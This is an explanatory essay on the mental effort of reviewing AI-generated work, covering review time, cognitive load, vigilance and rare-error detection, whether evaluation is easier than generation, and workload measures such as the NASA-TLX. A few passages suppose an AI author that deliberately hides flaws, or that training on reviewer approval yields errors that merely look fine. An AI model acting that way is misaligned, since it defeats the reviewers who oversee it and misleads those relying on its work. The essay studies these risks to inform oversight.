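# The mental effort of reviewing AI output, and why time saved can hide it

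## Clock time, cognitive load and mental effort

When an AI system drafts a report, writes a program or suggests a diagnosis, somebody usually has to review the result before anyone relies on it, which means reading, testing and correcting it. Psychologists have studied the mental effort of tasks for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to ask how that effort changes when a person reviews work instead of producing it, and whether the time AI saves is a good measure of the effort it saves.

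An analyst who used to spend three hours writing a market report might now spend one hour checking a draft written by an AI system. The two hours she saves are worth something, but her employer can't tell from them whether the remaining hour was easy or exhausting, or whether she looked closely enough to catch a wrong figure.

Cases like hers are becoming more common because AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, now finish long pieces of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that the company's engineers could not feasibly have done without the models. It also lists a formalization (a computer-checkable version) of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the models finished in 30 hours. Software does most of the checking for that proof, but no such software exists for a market report, so a person who did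 not do the work has to judge it.

### Wall-clock time and active human time

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a task to its end, whoever or whatever is working. Active human time is the part in which a person is working on the task. Suppose the analyst answers email during the twenty minutes the AI system needs to gather figures and write. The report then takes eighty minutes of wall-clock time and sixty minutes of active human time. When she wrote it by hand, the two were the same, apart from breaks.

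With a fast chatbot, the gap between elapsed time and time spent working hardly matters. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks and split the AI-assisted time into writing the prompt, waiting for the model and dealing with its response. Waiting took 2.89 seconds.

In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on Anthropic's study of its own workforce. Agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, the company's AI system. People were not necessarily idle during that time. While an agent waits, a person may be reading its output carefully or attending a meeting about something else, and both count equally as waiting time.

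Researchers therefore have to estimate active time, and their estimates can miss silent reading. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked from the messages people had typed to a coding agent. Twenty minutes of silent reading appears in the transcript only as a gap, which is a problem when reading is most of the job. METR's "time savings factor" is the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it, so the analyst's factor would be three.

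The "time without AI" can also mislead. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long each accepted change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors completed an estimated 24 hours or more of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Similarly, if the analyst's AI draft runs to twenty pages and she would have written only eight, the time she would have needed to write the other twelve does not count as time saved.

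### Cognitive load and mental effort

Even a perfect record of active time would not show how hard the person was working. Gwizdka (2010), in *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search*, points out that completion time measures load best when something outside the worker sets the pace, as on an assembly line. People who set their own pace speed up and slow down for many reasons. The analyst may linger over a section because it interests her, or stop early because she is hungry.

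From here on, cognitive load, or "load", means the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking about. Mental effort, or "effort", means the attention and working memory the person actually uses. Researchers don't all use the terms this way. Paas, Van Merrienboer and Adam (1994), in *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research*, call the task's demand "mental load" and use "cognitive load" as the umbrella term for mental load, mental effort and performance. Some of the researchers Gwizdka surveys treat load as a property of the task alone, and others treat it as a relation between the task and the person's capacity.

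When a task gets harder, people often try harder, and their results stay as good as before. Paas and colleagues give this as a reason to measure effort separately, because scores can hide the strain. People can also put in less effort than a task demands, which is the bigger worry for review.

*Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (Van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues, 2012) cites a standard definition of mental effort as the capacity a person actually allocates to a task, which can be taken to reflect the actual load. That is reasonable for students solving puzzles like one in the paper, "five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, so what day is tomorrow?", because a student who spends no effort has no answer, or only a guess. But a reviewer who spends no effort still has a complete and fluent report, because the AI system has already written it. If the analyst finds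 her hour undemanding, the draft may have needed little from her, or she may not have really read it.

Effort also varies over time. Gwizdka describes a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates the load at a given moment, its peak, its average, the load accumulated so far, and the overall load as the person perceives it. The same distinctions work for effort. In the analyst's hour, the introduction takes little effort, and then a table she has to reconcile with three source files takes a great deal. Her accumulated effort is the intensity of her effort summed over the time it lasts. An average over the hour would hide the peak at the table, where the demand may exceed what she can hold in mind.

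Her own judgment of the hour's overall workload is also a separate quantity. *A methodology for modeling and predicting mental workload*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation that tested this framework with 60 people, found that overall workload differed from momentary, average and accumulated workload.

Fatigue is a state of the person in which, after a stretch of effort, they are less able or less willing to make more. It depends on rest as well as accumulated effort. In *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported psychologists' view that mindless tasks give the brain a chance to recover. If they are right, the analyst's old three hours included tasks that allowed recovery, such as formatting charts or pasting in last quarter's boilerplate, and the new hour may include none. That would explain how a shorter working day could leave someone more tired.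 However, this is expert opinion in a news article, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

### Light review, full review and oversight

Checking a draft can involve very different amounts of work. In a light review, an analyst reads the draft once and fixes whatever looks wrong. In a full review, she traces each figure to its source, redoes the calculations and looks for omissions, which are hard to identify from the draft alone.

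The kind of output affects how much review it needs and how much people give it. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, contrasts code-completion tools, whose short suggestions a programmer can quickly accept or discard, with chat tools that return whole classes or test suites. The longer outputs need closer inspection and are riskier to accept unchecked. Garousi draws on eight sources, seven of them blogs and other practitioner writing, so the contrast describes working experience and does not measure how often the problem occurs.

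Unlike light or full review, human oversight includes the authority and the duty to accept, change or stop what the AI system does. A junior colleague might review the analyst's report thoroughly but have no say in whether it goes out. The analyst who signs the report makes that decision and is responsible for the errors.

Responsibility seems to change how people work. The software engineers in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they did extra work verifying, questioning and justifying AI output because their professional obligations required it. "I need to look through the result line by line," one of them said, adding that AI had not eased the load. These are self-reports, with no measured comparison, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone who must defend a report has to understand it, which takes more work than finding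 it acceptable.

The duty can also be impossible to fulfil. If the analyst's employer allows her fifteen minutes to review a report that needs an hour, she is still responsible for what she signs, but she cannot do the full review that her signature implies.

### What a shorter time can mean

With these terms in hand, the saved two hours have at least three explanations.

The job may simply have needed less work from her. The AI system found the figures and arranged them well, and an hour at her ordinary intensity was enough to check them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who used AI took about as long as people who worked alone, but rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers before comparing the groups, so sloppy work is an unlikely cause of the difference. Their tasks were small, though, such as naming ten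 Olympic medalists, and a bad answer to such a question is much easier to spot than a bad assumption in a market report. Time and rated effort were only weakly correlated, at 0.26, so even on simple tasks you can't reliably tell how hard the work felt from how long it took.

Or the hour may have been more intense. Writing a report includes stretches when the writer is only putting down decisions already made. Without those stretches, the work is one decision after another. Garousi calls this increased "decision density" and describes programmers who had to choose among several plausible versions of the same code.

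An experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) is closer to the analyst's situation. Some participants prepared from a case file without AI, and others had one of three forms of AI support. The support improved the quality of their preparation, but none of the forms reduced the effort they reported. Participants who received a ready-made AI analysis reported the most effort during preparation. They had to read both the analysis and the case file, so their ratings may reflect the extra reading as well as more effort per minute. An analyst who read only the draft and not its sources would avoid this effort, but she would have no way to catch the draft's errors.

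Employers can add to the intensity. If they respond to the saved hours by requiring three reports a day, the analyst no longer sets her own pace. In the Purdue dissertation, people juggling several tasks had a 29% lower workload when they set the pace than when the system did.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp's (2026) report for the polling company Gallup, describes a survey in which people who often use AI at work said they now spend fewer hours searching and writing. Most of them had noticed no difference in mental effort. The effort may have moved from writing to checking, or people may have filled the free time with other work that was just as demanding. The survey answers fit both explanations.

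The remaining explanation is that she checked less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) concludes from earlier research that AI-assisted work requires sustained oversight and that users often disengage just when it is most needed. The volume of output also tends to reduce checking. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic's study found that even nontechnical employees would need about half their workweek to read everything their Claude agents produce. People with other duties will presumably leave some of it unread.

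Checking that is skipped during review sometimes has to be done later. In the experiment behind *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people who had used a standard chatbot for an initial writing task spent additional time evaluating AI-generated content later, possibly because they had handed over the writing before they understood the subject and still had to work to understand it afterwards. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that delay adds to the work, because sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct. When a client queries a figure two weeks later, the analyst may spend an afternoon on a check that would have taken ten minutes during the review, and no one will subtract that afternoon from the two hours she saved.

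A real hour of review probably involves a mixture of effort levels. The reviewer may work through the main table with full concentration, judge the summary sound at a glance and never open the appendix. Nobody can tell from the sixty-minute total how much effort each part received.

Telling the explanations apart also requires knowing how much effort she spent and how many of the draft's errors she missed. Researchers estimate effort with questionnaires and response tests, but low effort could mean either that the review was easy or that she neglected it. Counting missed errors doesn't show how hard she worked, because a report can be free of errors after an easy hour of review or an exhausting one. If the draft had no errors to begin with, a clean report is no evidence that she checked it.

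## What reviewing demands, and when it is harder than producing

Suppose the analyst's AI draft contains this paragraph: "Household heat pump sales in the region rose 30% last year, from 40,000 units to 52,000. The rise followed the new subsidy, and we expect it to continue."

The 52,000 figure is wrong because it comes from a column in the sales spreadsheet that combines households and businesses. Households bought 44,000 heat pumps, so their purchases rose by 10%. The mistake is hard to spot because the arithmetic is correct, the source exists and the explanation is plausible.

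A full review of the paragraph has about eight steps. The analyst reads it, reconstructs its purpose, forms her own expectation of what it should say, compares the text with that expectation, checks the sources, decides, corrects, and answers for the result. The steps often overlap, and a light review skips several.

### Reviewing one paragraph

Reading is the easiest step in reviewing, and AI text can make it feel easier. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one more readable only about 30% of the time. That ease may be partly deceptive. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used eye-tracking data to train a model that predicts how long people spend on each word, then ran it on 496 pairs of human-written articles and AI rewrites. The model predicted that the rewrites, which had fewer words, would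 take less time to read overall but more time per word. These are only predictions, because nobody timed people reading the pairs. And if an AI draft is longer than what the analyst would have written, the extra length cancels any time saved by concise sentences.

Next she has to work out what the paragraph is for. It supports a forecast of household demand, so business sales don't belong in it. If she had written it herself, she would have known this when she opened the spreadsheet, because she would have been looking for the household column.

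In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar gap in industrial plants, where operators had to take over from automatic controls when something went wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand kept in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, which were more useful than raw readings. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture of the plant. An operator who had to take over suddenly didn't have it. The analyst is better off because her spreadsheet won't change while she thinks, but she too has to build such a picture before she can judge the paragraph.

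She also needs some idea of how much growth would be surprising. An analyst who has compiled these tables for ten years may find 30% suspiciously high, while a new hire who has only reviewed AI drafts may have no opinion. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge through use and feedback, and retrieve it well only if they use it often. She reported a concern that operators who had once run plants by hand were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

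When the analyst compares the paragraph with what she expected, the way it is written does little to help her find errors. In a colleague's rough draft, a clumsy sentence or a missing unit often marks a place where the writer was unsure, but an AI system can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one.

Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, offers a neurological explanation of why this comparison is tiring. When people type, the brain uses a forward model to predict how each keystroke will look, sound and feel. If the result differs, an error signal follows within 50 to 100 milliseconds, before the person is aware of a mistake. A reader of AI text has made no such prediction, so she has to evaluate the meaning deliberately, which takes 400 milliseconds or more and, in Hua's view, sustained concentration.

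This is a hypothesis based on research into movement and error detection, not on an experiment that compares people checking AI text with people checking their own. It also explains less than it seems to, because a forward model for typing catches slips of the finger, not mistakes about what to type. If the analyst had copied from the wrong column herself, she would have typed "52,000" as she intended and felt no mismatch. And if the account is right, a human colleague's report should be just as tiring to check, because the analyst didn't type that either.

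She can catch the error by checking the source, but searching the spreadsheet for "52,000" isn't enough, because the number is there. She has to read the column heading and notice that it covers businesses too. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that the length of an output is a poor guide to how long checking takes, because a brief answer can introduce an assumption that needs days of investigation, while a long summary of familiar material may be simple to assess. Sometimes checking takes more effort than the help saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload.

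Then she has to decide whether to accept the paragraph, change it or keep checking it. She can't rule out errors just because she hasn't found any, so she also has to choose when to stop.

Correcting the number is quick, but the rest of the paragraph depended on it. If household sales also grew by 10% the year before, there may be no rise in growth for the subsidy to explain, and the forecast needs a new basis. She is then doing the analysis the AI system was supposed to do.

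Finally, she signs the report and has to defend choices she didn't make. Bainbridge called monitoring automated plants "very boring but very responsible" and added that operators had no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility required.

### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What is left may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and it tends to include the difficult ones. The operator then faces them with less practice and less knowledge of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene.

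She thought one part of the operator's job, checking the automatic controller's decisions, was impossible. A company installs the controller because it makes better decisions than a person, and then asks a person to check them. The operator can't redo the calculations fast enough, so they can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the company automated the process because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgment.

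The analyst checking the heat pump paragraph is in a better position than the operator, because she can redo the calculation in seconds and is better than the AI system at judging which column matters. Her position gets closer to the operator's when an AI system reads ten thousand customer comments and reports that complaints about noise are rising. She can check a sample, but reading every comment would take the weeks of work she used AI to avoid. Bainbridge suggested that in such cases the computer should work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

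### Looking for rare errors

A better AI system makes fewer mistakes, which improves the report but means the reviewer must check more correct figures to find each error. If one figure in two hundred is wrong, an analyst may confirm a hundred correct figures before reaching it.

Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1940s in vigilance experiments, where people watch a display for occasional signals. Bainbridge drew on that work when she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Vigilance tasks look undemanding, and researchers long attributed the decline in attention to boredom and low arousal.

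Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed the evidence against that view. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher still when the task is more demanding. Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance falls. People also become more distressed and less engaged during the task, especially when it is difficult. Grier et al. (2003) similarly link such findings to a decline in the mental resources people use to process information, rather than to a drop in arousal.

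Helton and Russell (2015) describe a continuing dispute between overload theories, in which people run short of particular mental resources, and underload theories, in which the problem is monotony. Some researchers have tried to combine the two. An employer who believed the overload theory would give an analyst more rest, while one who believed the underload theory might give her more varied work.

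A report also differs from a radar screen because its errors, like the wrong heat pump figure, stay on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas the images that radiologists screen stay in view until they choose to move on. The half-hour limit therefore may not apply to documents, and experiments on searching for rare targets are a closer comparison.

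In the best-known of these studies, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants looked for a target that was either common or rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when one appeared in only 1% of trials. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

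People could miss more targets because they have become worse at recognizing them, or because they have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of non-targets they report by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

- Sensitivity, or how well the person tells targets from non-targets, is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
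- The criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A reviewer might at first catch 93% of wrong figures and wrongly query 3% of correct ones, then later catch only 70% but wrongly query just 0.2%. Her ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones (her sensitivity) is about 3.4 both times, but the amount of evidence she needs before querying a figure (her criterion) has risen from 0.2 to 1.2.

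*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found roughly this pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

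The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for people who get little feedback at work. It is unclear whether this applies to the analyst. Nobody tells her whether she was right to accept a paragraph, but every time she opens a source and finds the correct number, she gets the same evidence that errors are rare.

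Changes in the criterion may explain only some of the misses of rare targets. People may also stop searching sooner or stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Making people look more carefully has proved difficult. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts that failed, including using an eye tracker to show people which areas they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. Adding extra trials with known targets did help. In an experiment with 102 students, planting 50 targets among 250 ordinary trials led people to find more of the real ones. But in further experiments, the benefit depended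 on the planted targets resembling the real ones. So planting arithmetic mistakes in the analyst's drafts might do little to help her find a figure from the wrong column.

All of these experiments involve targets that people can recognize by sight. In a report, a wrong figure looks just like a right one until the analyst reads the column heading, so the miss rates don't carry over. The readiness to conclude that there is nothing to find probably does carry over.

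### The case that evaluation is easier than generation

Checking work is usually much easier than doing it, however, according to a well-known argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Jan Leike made this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while working on alignment at OpenAI. If it is right, people can supervise AI systems on tasks they would struggle to do themselves.

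Leike's examples include football fans, who can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial.

Leike's most detailed example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while reviewing it takes 12 hours if four reviewers spend three hours each. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of the decisions to accept papers rated highly enough for a talk or a highlighted slot.

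Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same faulty calculation. The reviewers had to decide whether a paper deserved a place at the conference, which is a much smaller job than guaranteeing that every number in it is correct.

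Leike's argument about employment has the same problem. He points out that a company spends far less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working, and that evaluation would be a waste of time if the company learned nothing from it. That is true, but a manager can judge an employee from a sample of their work and from results over a year, whereas the analyst has to judge a single report before anyone relies on it.

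Leike himself gives exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether encrypted data contains one. He says nutritional supplements are often poor because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check them. He also leaves open whether code is easier to check than to write when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. He thinks rewriting code from scratch could be easier than checking it if its author may have hidden a flaw on purpose.

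In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that what matters is whether the exceptions include the tasks people care about. He argued that academic research is not an exception.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle is much less general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, whom he understands to believe that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth says that if Christiano is right, delegation works in some deep and general sense, but he doesn't think people can rely on that.

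### What P versus NP can and can't show

Both sides appeal to the P versus NP problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in "polynomial time", meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

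In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to set each of n variables to true or false so that a long list of short conditions all hold. Checking a proposed answer means going down the list, but finding one by trying every combination could take 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

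The P ≠ NP conjecture is weaker support than it appears for the general principle that checking is easier than solving. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture implies only that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. It doesn't show how many real tasks have solutions that are easy to check.

For other problems, checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends. But Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

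But the person who delegates the task in this example doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. Similarly, the analyst could refuse any figure without its column heading. A reviewer who can send work back until it is easy to check has a much easier job than one who must assess whatever arrives.

That answer works best with a cooperative author. If the author is trying to get a flaw past the reviewer, or if training has rewarded an AI system for work that reviewers approve of, the remaining flaws may be the ones that look fine. The reviewer won't notice what she has missed, so her own experience is poor evidence that she caught everything. Researchers can get better evidence by planting flaws or by using tasks where they already know the answer.

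NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers, and reviewing has a similar asymmetry. Someone can prove that a report contains an error by pointing to it. If a colleague tells the analyst that the 52,000 includes businesses, she can confirm it in a minute. But there is usually no short proof that a report is free of errors, and signing it comes close to claiming that it is. Asking another AI system to list problems would help her, but after fixing them all she still wouldn't know whether the list was complete.

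### A machine-checked proof and a strategy memo

A recent result about 3-SAT shows how far good tools can shrink a review. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said, roughly, that for some fixed number δ greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. (P versus NP remains open. A method that took 2^√n steps would be fast enough to refute the hypothesis and still far too slow for P.)

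Lean checks every inference, so nobody has to follow each line of the argument to know that the conclusion follows. But people do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. They need to confirm that the proof uses the right definition of 3-SAT, that n is the number of variables, that the statement covers every δ, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. They also need to check how it counts steps, because if the definitions allowed a program to look up the answer in an unlimited table in a single step, Lean could certify a correct proof about a useless method.

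This takes expertise, but far less work than finding the proof or checking it by hand. It also doesn't get much harder as the proof gets longer, if the statement and definitions stay the same.

*Managing Verification Debt* treats understanding a proof as a separate job from checking it, using OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Software can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement captures the original problem and what the proof adds to mathematics. Mathematicians were still working through the Navier–Stokes manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 others at different stages of verification, some of which later needed revision or withdrawal.

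Suppose the analyst's employer asks an AI system for a strategy memo, and the memo recommends opening a heat pump repair business in the north of the region. The analyst can check the sales figures and the sums, but she can't run a test that shows whether the recommendation is right. Even if the company follows it and loses money, that wouldn't prove it wrong, because the alternatives might have lost more.

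To judge the memo properly, she has to consider options it leaves out, such as buying an existing repair firm, starting in the south, or doing nothing. She also has to estimate how competitors would respond and whether the company could hire enough technicians. This is most of the work of writing a strategy memo. If she had written it herself, she could have kept to options and evidence she knew well, but as a reviewer she has to assess whatever the AI system chose, which may include a market she has never studied.

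Rejecting a bad memo can be quick. If it assumes that the company can hire 200 technicians in a town with 20, the reviewer can stop reading. Most of the effort comes when she finds no obvious fault and has to decide whether that is enough to approve the memo.

Leike's more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, suggests that this kind of work is also a problem for AI research. He remains optimistic overall but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite a research effort that took up much of 2025. He adds that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and won't work the same way once people can't.

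### When each view holds

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Leike's comparison of 1,000 hours with 12 concerns the total time a task takes, whereas the research on vigilance concerns how demanding the work is while it lasts. An hour of checking can be more intense than an hour of writing and still take much less total effort than three hours of writing. This is probably normal for many everyday tasks.

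Reviewing is most clearly easier than producing when a quick test covers everything the reviewer cares about. A finished Sudoku can be checked this way, and Lean does most of the checking for a formal proof. Wei notes that anyone can quickly check whether a website works, but clicking through its pages won't show whether an attacker could steal the users' passwords.

Reviewing is also easier when the reviewer can reject anything that is hard to check and knows the subject well enough to notice a strange result, and when missing a few errors is acceptable. A conference can tolerate a weak paper, for example, and a company can survive a mediocre smartphone purchase. The more a reviewer needs to rule out every serious error, the closer the effort of a proper review gets to the effort of doing the work.

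Reviewing can take more effort than producing when the reviewer has to rebuild reasoning that a writer would have developed along the way, when the important mistakes are omissions, or when the author may be hiding something. Long outputs add to the effort if their parts depend on each other, since one wrong assumption can affect every page. When errors are rare, a proper review doesn't necessarily take more work, but people find it harder to keep reviewing properly.

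The heat pump paragraph meets both sets of conditions. The analyst can check the 52,000 in a minute if she opens the spreadsheet and reads the heading, which is less time than compiling the sales data herself would take. Checking whether the subsidy caused the rise could take days and requires the same research as writing that sentence responsibly.

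## How mental effort is measured

Researchers can't directly observe how hard someone concentrates while reviewing AI output. They can ask the reviewer, test how well she does a small second task at the same time, record her pulse or pupils, or track how she moves through the document. These methods measure different things, and their results often conflict.

### Load over time

A researcher first has to decide which kind of load in Xie and Salvendy's (2000) framework to measure. If L(t) is the intensity of the load at time t, in a task that lasts from time 0 to time T, then:

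- Momentary load is L(t).
- Peak load is the highest value that L(t) reaches.
- Accumulated load is ∫₀ᵀ L(t) dt, the total over the whole task.
- Average load is the accumulated load divided by T.

Suppose that writing the market report by hand takes the analyst 180 minutes at a steady intensity of 4 out of 10. Reviewing an AI draft takes her 45 minutes at 5, then 15 minutes at 9 while she reconciles the main table. Her peak intensity rises from 4 to 9 and her average from 4 to 6, but her accumulated load falls from 720 to 360. It would be true to say that reviewing was harder, judging by peak or average intensity, and also that it took half as much effort in total.

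These sums are accurate only if an intensity of 8 is exactly twice an intensity of 4. That isn't necessarily true on a rating scale, so totals like 720 and 360 are rough estimates at best.

The fifteen minutes with the table may dominate the analyst's rating of her overall load, because she doesn't average all sixty minutes. The model in *A methodology for modeling and predicting mental workload*, the Purdue dissertation, explained 78% of the variation in how long people took but only 42% of the variation in their workload ratings.

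### Ratings and the NASA-TLX

The easiest way to measure mental effort is to ask people how much a task took. The best-known questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s for work such as flying aircraft. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveys 550 studies that used or reviewed it, many of them in fields unrelated to aviation.

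The person rates a task on six scales, each a line with 20 equal intervals that converts to a score from 0 to 100. Then they go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is:

Workload = Σ (rating × weight) ÷ 15

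The analyst might fill it in like this after reviewing the draft:

| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
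| Performance | How successful she thinks she was (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work, mentally and physically | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed she felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 15 | 930 |

Her score is 930 ÷ 15 = 62.

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives the raw TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that weighting takes time, and that some earlier studies found a high correlation between raw and weighted scores. But highly correlated scores can still be far apart. The analyst's raw score is 270 ÷ 6 = 45, compared with a weighted score of 62, mainly because physical demand, which she considered irrelevant, counts for a sixth of the raw total. A raw score from one study and a weighted score from another could therefore differ this much for the same hour of work.

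The performance scale doesn't suit reviewing well. The analyst rated herself 20 because she thought the review had gone well. If a colleague had pointed out the wrong heat pump figure before she filled in the form, she might have put 80, and her score would have risen from 62 to 70 even though she had worked no harder. A reviewer who doesn't know she missed errors will tend to report a lower workload. NASA also found that the scale's direction, from good on the left to poor on the right, confused some people.

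People also define workload differently, according to NASA. Some judge it by mental demand or time pressure, regardless of how well they did, while others feel that if they did well, the workload must have been low. The weights are meant to reduce these differences. The questionnaire doesn't measure fatigue, because NASA found the fatigue scale in an earlier version irrelevant to workload and dropped it. A study of whether reviewing leaves people tired therefore needs a separate question.

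The timing and wording of the question matter too. NASA reports that people who rated a simulated task afterwards, while watching a replay, gave much the same answers as people who rated it as they worked. Without a replay, people have to rely on memory. A general impression is also no substitute for a rating of the task itself. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the software company SAP tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort, but gave higher load ratings to the specific tasks in which they had used it.

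The NASA-TLX is widely used, but its original documentation is thin. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, lists a test of validity in NASA's 1986 publication but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales belong together statistically.

### The detection-response task

Researchers can measure mental effort without relying on the analyst's opinion by giving her a second, very simple task while she reviews. If the review takes up most of her attention, she does the second task worse.

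The detection-response task is a standardized test of this kind. *Road vehicles* (2016), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), specifies it for measuring how much phones, navigation systems and similar devices distract drivers, but also allows its use at a desk. The signal is a small light or a vibration against the skin that lasts for up to a second. It comes at random intervals of three to five seconds, so the person can't anticipate it, and they press a button as soon as they notice it.

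A press counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. A faster press is too quick to be a reaction, and if no press comes in that time, the researcher records a miss. At about 15 signals a minute, an hour of review produces about 900 measurements. The researcher compares the analyst's response times and misses with a baseline recorded while she does nothing but respond to signals.

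Slower responses indicate load because noticing a signal and deciding to press draw on the same limited capacity that people use to plan, decide and hold information in mind. ISO treats this capacity as a single resource that isn't tied to any one sense. If the analyst usually responds in 400 milliseconds but takes 550 while she traces the 52,000 to its column, the tracing has probably left less attention for the signal.

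ISO describes the test as a measure of cognitive load. For reviewing, it comes closer to measuring mental effort, because an analyst who skims the draft will respond quickly to the test no matter how demanding a full review would have been.

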